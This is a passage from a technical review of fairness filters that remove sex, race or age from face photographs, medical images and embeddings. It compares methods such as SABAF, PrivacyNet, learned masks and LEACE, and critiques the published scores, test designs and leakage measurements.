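| CSAD | 29.13% | 46.51% |
| BCL | 33.44% | 46.86% |
| Domain-independent training | 33.94% | 46.89% |
| SABAF | 32.22% | 48.72% |

Kim and colleagues developed LNL, and Nam and colleagues developed LfF. Domain-independent training learns one set of features for everyone but a separate classifier for each sex.

Compared with the ordinary classifier on the extreme set, SABAF gained 14.8 points. The best competitor gained 13.0 with the same photographs, nearly nine-tenths of SABAF's improvement, while the ordinary classifier gained only 1.4 from them. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining the new data with some method of removing bias, and the choice of method matters much less.

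The same control gave a similar result on Adult, the census data on income. An ordinary classifier trained on the extreme version was right on only 1.19% of the conflicting records. With additional records and machine-made income labels, the best competitor reached 57.52% and SABAF reached 60.56%. A filter that had the additional records but no income labels reached 57.63%, so the machine-made labels added about three points.

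The filter does have an advantage not reflected in these scores, because it already reached 47.17% without any hair labels for the extra photographs, slightly more than the best competitor reached with them.

### How precise the scores are

With only 360 conflicting images, chance has a noticeable effect. If a classifier's true accuracy is 48%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 360) = 0.026,

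or 2.6 percentage points. Another 360 photographs of the same kind could easily give 45% or 51%. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 1.9 points.

The margins in the paper are smaller, such as 48.06% ± 0.82 for the filter with generated faces. That margin describes how much the result varied over five training runs, all tested on the same photographs, so it leaves out chance variation in which photographs the test set contains. Two methods tested on the same photographs share some of that variation, so a comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone. Even so, SABAF's lead of 1.83 points in the FFHQ control amounts to fewer than seven photographs, and BiaSwap's lead over SABAF on the original training set amounts to less than one photograph. The Adult result is more reliable because its conflicting test set has 3,538 records, with a standard error of about 0.8 points.

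Some of the published figures also contradict each other. On the extreme set, the formula for aligned accuracy gives 2 × 66.31 − 32.22 = 100.4% for SABAF alone and 101.7% for EnD, which are both impossible. For heavy makeup, SABAF with FFHQ scored 71.59% on the unbiased set and 38.64% on the conflicting one, which implies an aligned accuracy of 104.5%. The two scores in each pair cannot both be averages over the same runs and the same balanced images. An error of this size would not erase the 33-point gain on the original training set, but it is larger than most of the differences between competing methods.

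### Other attributes, ages and backgrounds

Li and colleagues repeated the test for the 23 attributes they class as unrelated to sex, and the average gains were smaller than those for blond hair.

| Average conflicting accuracy, 23 attributes | Extreme training sets | Original training set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 21.53% | 71.85% |
| SABAF alone | 22.45% | 78.76% |
| SABAF with FFHQ | 34.98% | 79.78% |
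| SABAF with generated faces | 36.29% | 80.23% |

On the original training set, the filter alone gained about 7 points on average, compared with 33 for blond hair. Auxiliary data then added less than two points.

The averages under extreme bias hide large differences between attributes. An ordinary classifier trained on a set where eyeglasses and sex always went together was right on 90.41% of the conflicting images. For big noses it was right on 5.44%, and for big lips on 4.92%. This fits Nam and colleagues' finding about easy and hard attributes. Glasses are at least as easy to see as a person's sex, while a "big" nose is a matter of judgement, so the network relies on sex instead. With generated faces, the filter raised accuracy for big noses to 20.03%, but the classifier still followed sex in four cases out of five.

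In the IMDb experiment, the classifier instead predicts sex and the filter removes age, mainly by blurring the photographs and adding wrinkles to young faces.

| Method | Trained on EB1, tested on EB2 | Trained on EB2, tested on EB1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 59.9% | 57.8% |
| LNL | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| EnD | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| CSAD | 70.4% | 68.1% |
| SABAF alone | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| SABAF with generated faces | 75.7% | 70.3% |

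The bias here is as extreme as in the CelebA set of blond women and non-blond men, yet even the ordinary classifier does better than chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to age. The largest age group in EB1 is 25 to 29 among the women and 40 to 44 among the men. Actors in these two groups do not look very different, so age is a poor shortcut, and a network is more likely to learn the signs of sex.

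The test is also seriously flawed because EB2 contains 1,744 women and 15,056 men. A program that always answered "man" would score 89.6%, well above every method in the table. The first column therefore mostly measures how often a classifier recognises young men. The ordinary classifier's scores also match those in *EnD* (2021) after rounding, so Li and colleagues may have taken them from earlier work instead of training the classifier again. If so, part of the filter's lead could come from differences in training.

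Kim and colleagues set aside a third group of photographs, with people of both sexes in both age ranges, as a general test set. The ordinary classifier trained on EB1 scored 84.4% on this set but 59.9% on EB2. According to Li and colleagues, the general test set has the same bias as EB1, in that the women tend to be younger and the men older. This probably explains the higher score, and it means that an ordinary test set like this one hides the classifier's reliance on the bias.

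Waterbirds, the last image dataset, has no protected attribute in the usual sense. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most training images show the bird against its expected background. The filter removes cues about the background by tinting land scenes blue and giving water scenes a blurred, leafy texture. The results use worst-group accuracy, which is a method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies least accurately.

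| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 97.26% | 72.60% |
| LfF | 91.22% | 78.04% |
| JTT | 93.34% | 86.72% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | 93.50% | 91.40% |
| SABAF alone | 93.37% | 92.06% |
| SABAF with auxiliary data | 94.24% | 93.21% |

SABAF alone leads Group DRO by 0.66 points, which is less than the variation between its training runs. Its auxiliary data was close to ideal because Li and colleagues cut the birds out of their pictures and pasted them onto land and water backgrounds in equal numbers, but nobody can separate a person's sex from a photograph this way.

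### What the balanced tests miss

Conflicting accuracy is an average over two groups. An ordinary classifier's 52.52% on the original CelebA set could mean that it is right on 95% of the non-blond women and 10% of the blond men. For the filter alone, a score of 85.29% means that accuracy on the worse group is between 70.6% and 85.3%. Even the upper end is below the 88.3% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the worst group on the same target, though their method also trains on hair labels. With auxiliary data, the filter's upper limit rises to 88.7%, but its accuracy on the worse group could be much lower.

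These methods are also hard to tune. The best settings are easiest to find by measuring accuracy on images that go against the bias and are labelled for both attributes, but a developer whose archive contains no blond men has no such images. If the developer did have some, they could also be added to the training set, and the bias would no longer be extreme. Scores that depend on this tuning are therefore higher than a developer without such images should expect.

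The extreme training sets are also artificial. In the original CelebA training set, only 55% of the images are aligned for blond hair, compared with the 95% to 99.5% that Nam and colleagues used for digits. Li and colleagues argue that strong bias is common in practice, citing a diabetes dataset of 768 people in which age is closely connected with the diagnosis. But 148 of the 500 people without diabetes are in the older group, so the dataset contains many cases that go against the bias. Li and colleagues' results on the original training set are a better guide to such data than their results under extreme bias.

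A test set balanced for one protected attribute can still be unbalanced for others. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) study classifiers that can use several shortcuts at once in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*. Their CelebA task is to predict the sex label, and the shortcuts are lipstick and heavy makeup. A method that stops a classifier from relying on lipstick may make it rely more on makeup, and a test balanced only for lipstick could miss the change. Balancing for every attribute at once soon becomes impossible, because each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and CelebA contains only 234 men labelled as wearing heavy makeup.

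Dwivedi and colleagues therefore propose a measure called *scaled bias amplification* (SBA), which does not need a balanced test set. For each attribute m and each class g, it compares the share of images with m that the classifier assigns to g with the share that truly belong to g:

SBA = average over g and m of |predicted share − true share| / √n,

where n is the number of test images with attribute m. Suppose 400 test images show lipstick, 95% of them are of women, and the classifier says "woman" for 97%. The gap is 2 percentage points, and dividing by √400 = 20 gives 0.1. The division gives common attributes less weight than rare ones, though the square root keeps very rare attributes from dominating. Some of the published scores exceed 1, which the formula cannot produce from proportions between 0 and 1, so they presumably use percentages, as in this example.

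The next table compares an ordinary classifier, BAdd (the strongest earlier method in the paper) and GMBM (the paper's own method). GMBM first trains a separate network to detect each known shortcut and adds the networks' outputs to the classifier's features, so that training exposes how the shortcuts affect the prediction. It then removes these networks and trains the classifier further, penalizing it for sensitivity to the same shortcuts.

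| Method | Conflicting accuracy, lipstick | Conflicting accuracy, makeup | SBA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 89.1% | 84.7% | 0.37 |
| BAdd | 93.0% | 91.0% | 1.39 |
| GMBM | 94.5% | 92.0% | 0.35 |

BAdd is much more accurate than the ordinary classifier on conflicting images but has by far the worst SBA. This may be because SBA uses the absolute size of the gap. It penalises a classifier that predicts "man" too often for people wearing lipstick as heavily as one that predicts "woman" too often, so a method that overcorrects can appear to amplify the bias. SBA can also miss errors. If a classifier misclassifies ten women and ten men wearing lipstick, the predicted shares stay the same and the gap is zero. SBA is therefore useful alongside conflicting accuracy but cannot replace it.

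GMBM's SBA on CelebA is barely better than the ordinary classifier's, which Dwivedi and colleagues take as a sign that sex and makeup remain partly entangled. The improvement is clearer on digits where both the digit and the background have a misleading colour. At the strongest bias they tested, accuracy on the unbiased set was 25.5% for the ordinary classifier, 69.5% for BAdd and 74.6% for GMBM. GMBM needs a label for every shortcut during training.

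BiasEdit, the image-editing method of Seo and colleagues, finds the shortcut automatically. It selects the most informative keyword, which prevents it from choosing a rare coincidence, such as snow that appears in only one photograph. But it selects only one keyword for each class, so a second shortcut could remain in the data. Seo and colleagues test it on Colored MNIST, BFFHQ, Waterbirds and the collection of dogs and cats that Kim and colleagues divided by fur colour. They describe these as small, controlled datasets for studying bias. The evaluation of this 2026 method still relies partly on test designs from 2018.

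These results don't show whether filters are better or worse than the newer methods. Dwivedi and colleagues' comparison includes no filter, and their CelebA scores are for predicting sex, the attribute that SABAF removes. The two sets of results also can't be safely linked through the method they share. That method, which Li and colleagues call BCL, raised average conflicting accuracy on their 23 attributes from 71.85% to 77.81%. But in Dwivedi and colleagues' lipstick test, where it is called BC-BB, it scored 85.8%, over three points below the ordinary classifier.

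## Recovering the attribute after filtering

Accuracy on bias-conflicting images measures how much a classifier still relies on sex, but not how much the filtered images still reveal about sex. Researchers measure the latter with an attacker, a model that predicts sex from the filtered images. The result depends heavily on which images the attacker was trained on.

### Fixed and retrained attackers

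A *fixed* attacker is an existing sex classifier trained on ordinary photographs and tested on filtered ones. A *retrained* attacker is trained on filtered photographs with their true sex labels, then tested on other filtered photographs.

Suppose a filter turned every photograph into a negative. A fixed attacker would probably do badly because it was not trained on negatives. A retrained attacker would do about as well as on the originals, since a negative contains all the same detail. In general, a reversible change leaves I(Z;A) unchanged. A fixed attacker may therefore fail simply because the images look unfamiliar.

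Only the test with a retrained attacker measures what a later classifier could learn about sex from filtered photographs. Like that attacker, a hair classifier may be trained on filtered photographs, and in biased data any remaining signs of sex help it predict the hair label. It may learn these signs less thoroughly than an attacker would, because the hair label is usually an imperfect substitute for the sex label. But in the extreme CelebA set the two labels coincide, so training a hair classifier is the same as training an attacker.

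Even a retrained attacker gives only a minimum estimate of leakage, because a better attacker might find more. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that later users may recover an attribute if their models are more powerful than those the filter's designers used to hide it. Sometimes a model of the same type is enough. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), a classifier of the same type as the filter's adversary could not predict the attribute from the filtered data at all. The same type of classifier succeeded after standard scaling, which gives every number in the data a similar range, so the filter had hidden the information from one adversary without removing it.

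One precaution is to try several attackers, because agreement among them makes it less likely that the measured leakage depends on one poorly chosen attacker. Wang and colleagues did this for the network that recognises objects in COCO photographs. Their attackers with two to four layers guessed sex from the network's answers with 70% to 71% accuracy, and halving the training data made little difference. A single-layer attacker reached 68.8%.

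### PrivacyNet and existing face software

A fixed attacker is a reasonable test if the concern is existing software. In *PrivacyNet*, Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2020) wanted to prevent anyone from running photographs stored for face recognition through existing software to profile people by sex, race or age without their consent.

Their filter takes a photograph and a set of target labels, such as the opposite sex or an older age group. Training rewards it for meeting four conditions:

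- The altered face looks real.
- An attribute classifier assigns it the target labels.
- A face-recognition network still matches it to the original person.
- The filter can turn it back into the original photograph when given the original labels.

Mirjalili and colleagues trained the filter on CelebA and MORPH, another face dataset. They tested it on five datasets, using three existing sex classifiers that had not been used to train it. They measured each classifier's *equal error rate*, which is its error rate at the threshold where it misclassifies equal shares of women and men. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

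When the filter altered sex, the equal error rate of a commercial classifier rose to between 20% and 40%, and the rates of the two other classifiers rose above 60%. A commercial race classifier's equal error rate rose from about 1% to about 20% on two datasets and 10% on two others. Age estimates were normally off by about five years, but they were off by 15 to 20 years when the filter aimed for the oldest group. Face-recognition programs still matched the altered photographs almost as well as the originals.

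An error rate above 60% is worse for privacy than 50% because anyone can reverse the classifier's answers, as with the sex-swapped X-rays. With only two sex labels, a filter that aims for a different label always aims for the opposite one. A retrained attacker might still read the true label, as happened with the smiles in Martinsson and colleagues' experiment. PrivacyNet's results therefore show that it confuses some existing programs, not that the altered faces lack information about sex.

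The face-recognition requirement is a more basic obstacle, because a person's identity determines their sex label. An image that still perfectly identifies the person therefore contains all the information about sex, however many classifiers it confuses. Embeddings designed for private face recognition have the same problem. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) recovered gender from such embeddings with up to about 90% accuracy and concluded that researchers commonly overestimate the protection. The risk varies with the method, though. A different attack, in *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection* (Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues, 2023), was only 49% to 64% accurate against randomly shuffled embeddings.

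### Where a photograph shows sex

When an attacker succeeds, a developer still needs to know which parts of the image to change. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) investigated this by hiding different parts of photographs from COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday scenes. The labels record perceived gender. For COCO, the researchers took them from the wording of image captions.

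For each way of altering the images, they trained a new ResNet-50 as the attacker and tested it on images altered in the same way. In a few tests, they reduced each image to a handful of numbers and trained simpler attackers on those. The table gives AUC as a percentage, so 50% is chance.

| What the COCO classifier receives | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full image | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
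| Scene, with the person's exact outline filled in | 79.6% |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| Scene, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| White rectangle showing only the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue values of the image | 58.0% |

Most of the information about sex is in the person's appearance, since removing the scene barely changes the result. But the classifiers can still infer sex from the scene when the person is completely hidden. They associated city backgrounds with women and athletic scenes with men.

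Body positions help predict gender because the men in these photographs tend to be smaller in the frame and in action, while the women tend to be larger and standing still. On average, women fill 18% of a COCO training image and men fill 13%. Average colours also help because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, and many photographs of women are close-ups in which the person's skin is generally lighter. The model that used these colours was a simple logistic regression on three numbers.

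The weakest of these cues would help an attacker little. If the scores for women and men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 58% corresponds to about 56% accuracy on a set with equal numbers of women and men, and an AUC of 70.8% to about 65%. A developer might tolerate 56% accuracy, but 65% is harder to ignore because covering the whole person is already a drastic filter.

OpenImages gave similar results, with AUCs of 63.1% when a rectangle hid the person and 59.1% for the three colours. Some of the cues carry over between datasets. With the person hidden, a classifier trained on COCO reached 60.7% on OpenImages, and one trained on OpenImages reached 57.9% on COCO. Both figures are lower than when the training and test images came from the same dataset, so part of what the classifiers learned was specific to each dataset.

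Meister and colleagues also replaced each COCO image with a list of the objects it contained, drawn from 80 categories. A logistic regression predicted gender from these lists alone with an AUC of 75.4%. Skateboards, ties and snowboards indicated men, while hair driers, handbags and teddy bears indicated women. Removing the most predictive objects lowered the AUC, but no small group of objects accounted for all of the predictive power. Even ten objects chosen at random gave an AUC of 58.0%.

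This last test shows why the scene is difficult to filter. Many developers use COCO specifically for recognising those 80 kinds of object, so a filter that removes the snowboard to hide the person's sex also removes something the classifier needs to find.

### A mask that learns what to hide

Instead of choosing the parts to cover by hand, Wang and colleagues trained a network to choose them. The network, a U-Net, produces a mask M with a value for every part of the image. Multiplying the image X by the mask gives the filtered image X̂ = M · X, in which some areas are dark or faint. The loss has three parts:

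L = β‖X − X̂‖₁ + L_task(X̂, Y) − λ L_adv(X̂, A).

The first part penalises every change to the image, so the network hides as little as it can. L_task is the error of a classifier that recognises objects or actions in the filtered image. L_adv is the error of an adversary that tries to predict sex from the same image, and its minus sign means the mask is trained to increase this error. The filter needs target labels, so it is not target-agnostic.

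They tested the mask on COCO and on imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with actions such as cooking and lifting. For each method, they trained a new attacker to guess sex from the recognition network's scores. F1 measures recognition quality from 0 to 100, combining the share of the network's answers that are right with the share of the true labels it finds.

| Change to the images | Attacker, COCO | F1, COCO | Attacker, imSitu | F1, imSitu |
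|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.46% | 53.75 | 76.93% | 40.11 |
| Faces blacked out | 69.53% | 51.81 | 75.69% | 37.29 |
| Learned mask | 68.49% | 52.82 | 71.32% | 36.88 |
| Rectangle over people | 64.00% | 41.81 | 63.14% | 22.75 |

On COCO, the learned mask beats blacking out faces on both measures, but it lowers the attacker's accuracy by only two points. On imSitu it lowers that accuracy more, but it also lowers F1 by over three points. Covering people with rectangles hides sex better than the mask does but makes recognition much worse, especially for actions, which are hard to identify when the person performing them is hidden.

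Some of this leakage is unavoidable because the true labels reveal sex. An attacker given COCO's true object labels predicted sex with 67.72% accuracy. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the attacker's accuracy with that of one given true labels with random errors added, as they did in their test of balanced data. The mask reduced the gap between the two from 9.93 to 8.02 points on COCO (about a fifth) and from 20.47 to 15.49 points on imSitu (about a quarter). Applying the adversary to the recognition network's last convolutional layer instead of the image reduced the gap by more than half on COCO and by about two-thirds on imSitu.

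The figures for the mask may also overstate how well it hides sex, because the attackers received only the scores that the recognition network computed from the masked images. Those scores probably contain much less information about sex than the images do.

In the example pictures, the mask often covers faces and clothing, and Wang and colleagues describe it as hiding selected features of people. Meister and colleagues trained the same kind of mask on COCO and counted the pixels it removed. They found that 76.8% of these were in the surrounding scene and the rest were on people. On average, the mask hid a fifth of the background. They conclude that most of the information the mask removes comes from the scene and may include parts that object recognition needs.

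People fill less than a fifth of a typical COCO image, so a mask that removed pixels at random would take roughly 85% of them from the background. The learned mask takes 76.8% from the background, so it favours people, but much less than the example pictures suggest. However, a pixel count is a rough measure of information. A face covers few pixels but reveals a lot about sex, so the 23.2% of removed pixels that fall on people could account for more of the hidden information than the rest. Either way, any background object in the hidden fifth becomes harder to recognise.

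### Race in medical images

People can see most of the cues that a filter has to remove from a photograph. But neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe nobody can do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images, 0.87 to 0.90 on chest CT scans from other sources, and 0.81 on mammograms.

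They first looked for simple explanations, but none of the variables they tested predicted race nearly as well as the images themselves. Body-mass index had an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses attached to the images reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65.

The researchers then degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the images had lost most of their visible structure. With strong high-pass filtering, the networks still predicted race from images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. The AUC was 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred images and 0.74 to 0.80 on images with added noise. Even when images were reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, the networks predicted race better than chance.

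Cutting out part of the image did not stop networks from predicting race either. In most cases, they could predict it from one ninth of an X-ray almost as well as from the whole. They could also use the lungs alone or everything except the lungs, though less well than the full image. A filter that targets particular regions or levels of detail therefore has little chance of removing all signs of race.

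Some medical images reveal less about the patient. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports AUCs from 0.642 to 0.986 for eleven combinations of medical dataset and patient attribute. Every attribute it tested on chest X-rays had an AUC above 0.9, so chest X-rays, Gichoya and colleagues' main example, are among the hardest cases for a filter.

Researchers still disagree about what the networks detect. *RadDiff* (2026) describes a system that puts the differences between two sets of images into words. The researchers trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays of White, Asian and Black patients, then compared the images it most confidently labeled White with those it most confidently labeled Asian. The White set more often showed certain medical devices, such as implanted ports and breathing tubes. They conclude that non-medical differences, such as hospital practice,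 largely explain how networks predict race. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it shows that devices differ between the sets but not that the classifier used them. Gichoya and colleagues also found that race remained predictable when all the images came from one hospital location or one type of equipment.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, asked how much information about race a network retains when it learns to diagnose disease. They trained a network on chest X-rays from one hospital, froze it, and trained a new classifier to predict race from its internal features. They did this with full images, images cropped to a box around the lungs, and images with everything outside the lungs masked out. The table shows AUCs for X-rays from a second hospital.

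| Images | Race | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Everything but the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping slightly reduced the information about race and barely worsened diagnosis. Masking reduced that information further but made diagnosis noticeably worse. On new images from the first hospital, cropping did not reduce the information about race (0.639 before and 0.641 after), so cropping's benefit is modest and depends on the data.

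In the first row, the features of this diagnostic network gave an AUC of only 0.62 for predicting race, while a network trained to predict race can reach about 0.98 on chest X-rays. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the amount of training data and whether the network was frozen, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that a network trained for diagnosis may discard most of the information about race in an X-ray.

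### Whether complete removal is feasible or necessary

Meister and colleagues conclude that removing all signs of gender from image datasets is "largely infeasible". Gichoya and colleagues think making medical image networks "colorblind" to race may be impossible.

When Meister and colleagues reduced COCO images to 28 by 28 pixels and removed the colour, the AUC for predicting sex fell to 51.9%, almost chance. This removed nearly all signs of sex but destroyed the picture. Removing every sign while keeping the image useful is harder, because the signs are spread across the whole picture and include some of the objects that a classifier has to find. Portraits show less of the surrounding scene, but a retrained attacker could still identify sex 84.74% of the time after the recommended SABAF filter was applied.

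Both groups also say that a readable attribute is not necessarily harmful. Meister and colleagues point out that their AUC shows whether a classifier can find a difference between images of women and men, and does not measure fairness. A later classifier may not use that difference, and using it may not hurt anyone. Gichoya and colleagues likewise say that the ability to predict race is not itself the important issue. They worry about it because earlier studies had found that X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in Black patients.

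An accurate classifier can also reveal an attribute without misusing it. For example, a perfect makeup detector would reveal sex. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that being able to predict a group from a network's features does not by itself explain unequal performance between groups.

A classifier can have similar AUCs across racial groups and still produce more false positives in one group than another. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 classifiers for chest X-rays, using the AUC to measure how well each separated ill patients from healthy ones within each racial group. No classifier showed a statistically significant difference in AUC between the groups in either of two hospitals. But each classifier used the same threshold for everyone,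 and false positive rates at that threshold differed significantly for 107 classifiers in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. A hospital might reduce these differences by adjusting the threshold for each group, without filtering the images.

Finding out whether a particular classifier uses the attribute requires a separate test. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) removed age and sex from the features of networks that detect disease in retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The predictions got worse in all 12 combinations of network and task. The networks may have used age and sex as shortcuts, or a disease such as glaucoma may change the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, so that removing age also removes signs of disease.

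To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each ill patient with a healthy patient of similar age, and of the same sex where there were enough patients. Within such pairs, age and sex couldn't help predict the diagnosis, but signs that disease and ageing share still could. On one glaucoma dataset, removing age and sex had lowered the AUC by as much as 0.09, and this loss disappeared among the pairs. The losses in the other tasks shrank to almost nothing. The networks had therefore mostly used age and sex as shortcuts. The glaucoma result comes from only 79 pairs, which is too few to rule out a small biological overlap.

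If a classifier uses a shortcut, weakening that shortcut can help even when an attacker can still read the attribute. Networks rely more on cues that are easy to learn, as Nam and colleagues found with coloured digits, so a filter may only need to make the signs of sex less useful than the signs of the target. SABAF's results fit this explanation. SABAF made hair classification much more accurate on images that go against the bias, even though sex remained easy to recover.

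Medical images provide similar evidence. Parikh and colleagues used several methods to remove sex from the features of chest X-ray networks, then trained new attackers to predict sex from the filtered features. The most effective method lowered the attackers' AUC from 0.98 to between 0.60 and 0.64, while the AUC for diagnosis fell by only about 0.01. No method removed sex completely. They suspect that earlier papers reported good results partly because incomplete removal discouraged networks from using sex as a shortcut without destroying the evidence needed for diagnosis.

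Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, also found a benefit from partial removal. They erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could recover from chest X-ray embeddings. Afterwards, the rate at which the system misclassified ill patients as healthy differed less between age groups.

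## Filtering embeddings instead of images

Askari and Golnari edited the embeddings of X-rays rather than the X-rays themselves. Filtering embeddings has become attractive because many developers now train only a small classifier on embeddings from a large pretrained model.

Embeddings are also smaller than images. A CelebA photograph consists of 116,412 numbers, while each embedding in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, by He, Li and colleagues (2026), has 768. Hospitals that share embeddings instead of X-rays need less storage and send less data, and the recipients need less computing power.

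Filtering embeddings also makes the filter simpler. SABAF took about 26 hours to train, partly because it has to generate realistic faces. An embedding filter only has to change a list of numbers, and for some filters a single formula is enough. In He and colleagues' CelebA experiments, fitting such a filter and then training and testing all the classifiers and attackers took 50 seconds on average.

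### Linear guardedness and LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known formula. It aims to remove only the information about an attribute that a linear classifier can use. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. An embedding is *linearly guarded* if no such classifier predicts the attribute better than a constant guess, as measured by the convex losses that developers normally use in training, such as the log-loss.

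Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers cannot predict a person's group better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding. The average of a linear score over all women equals the score of their average embedding, so if women and men have the same average embedding, they also have the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing everyone's score with that shared average cannot increase the average loss, so a constant guess is at least as good as any linear classifier.

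Many edits make the averages equal, including replacing every embedding with zeros. Among edits that are linear apart from a constant shift, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new:

Z = E − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (E − μ).

E is the original embedding, Z the filtered one and μ the average embedding. Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by Σ^−½ *whitens* the data, rescaling it so that it is spread equally in every direction. P extracts the part of the embedding that lies along the line between the two groups' averages. Σ^½ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original. For a yes-or-no attribute, this removes one direction out of 768.

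Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first, e₁, is 1 for blond people and −1 for everyone else. The second, e₂, is 1 for women and −1 for men. Half the people are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are blond. The average woman is then at (0.6, 1) and the average man at (−0.6, −1), and the LEACE formula becomes

Z = (e₁ − 0.6e₂, 0).

| | Share of people | Original | After LEACE |
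|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Blond men | 10% | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Non-blond women | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Non-blond men | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

Deleting the second number would not be enough, because women would still average 0.6 on the first number and men −0.6. LEACE also adjusts the first number, which brings both averages to zero. Whitening keeps the change small, and the points move by a mean squared distance of 1.36. Projecting them straight onto a line at right angles to the difference between the averages would also make the averages equal, but it would move the points by 1.53.

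The last column shows that the guarantee is narrow. Its four values belong to non-blond women, non-blond men, blond women and blond men, from lowest to highest. A nonlinear classifier with three thresholds could identify everyone's sex. Even one threshold helps a little, since answering "man" for every value above −1 is right for 60% of people. However, a linear classifier trained on these data would learn to give everyone the same score.

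Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using embeddings from the language model BERT. After filtering, logistic regression could no longer predict a person's sex better than chance. Accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women's and men's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the filtered embeddings, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. The gap can persist because it compares women and men in the same profession, whereas LEACE only equalises the average embeddings of all women and all men.

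### Guarding the population or guarding each class

He and colleagues proved that these two aims conflict. Embeddings are guarded globally if women and men have the same average embedding across the whole population. They are guarded within classes if blond women and blond men have the same average, and so do non-blond women and non-blond men. When hair colour and sex are associated, embeddings can meet both conditions only if blond and non-blond people also have the same average, which leaves linear classifiers no average difference between them to use.

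To see why, take any linear score and suppose that, once hair colour is known, sex makes no difference to its average. Let g₁ be the average for blond people and g₀ the average for everyone else. If a share π_w of women and π_m of men are blond, then

average for women = g₀ + π_w(g₁ − g₀)

average for men = g₀ + π_m(g₁ − g₀).

The difference is β(g₁ − g₀), where β = π_w − π_m measures the association. Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so either β is zero, meaning that women and men are equally often blond, or g₁ equals g₀, meaning that the score no longer separates the hair colours on average. In CelebA, β for blond hair is 0.24 − 0.02 = 0.22.

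LEACE therefore keeps hair colour but creates new differences between men and women within each class. In the example above, blond women end up at 0.4 and blond men at 1.6, so anyone who knows that a person is blond can tell the person's sex from this value.

Filtering also makes hair colour harder to read. Before filtering, every blond person was 2 units from every non-blond person on the first number. Afterwards, blond women are only 0.8 from non-blond men, while blond men are 3.2 from non-blond women. The smaller distance applies to 64% of pairs of a blond and a non-blond person, and it leads to more errors because real embeddings are noisy.

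He and colleagues turned this into a forecast. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the classes are equally well separated in both groups, the AUC for pairs that follow the association falls to

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2),

where Δ is the distance between the classes within each group, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For instance, if β is 0.77 and the AUC within each group is 0.90, the AUC for these pairs is only about 0.62.

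Their alternative, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), uses the same formula but removes different directions. One is the difference between women and men among blond people, and the other is the same difference among non-blond people. It leaves the overall difference that arises because more women are blond. In the example, the two directions coincide, and the filter gives

Z = (e₁, 0.6e₁).

All blond people are now at (1, 0.6) and everyone else is at (−1, −0.6). An attacker who guesses that a blond person is a woman is still right 80% of the time, but that guess requires only hair colour. Global guardedness is the linear counterpart of demographic parity, and guardedness within classes is the counterpart of equalized odds.

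TC-LEACE is not target-agnostic, because it needs target labels when it is fitted, though not when it is applied. A hospital that permits several tasks would need a separate filter for each. Releasing several filtered versions of the same embeddings would also be risky, because if two filters removed entirely different directions, an attacker who matched patients across the versions would have all the information in the originals.

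### Chest tubes in X-rays

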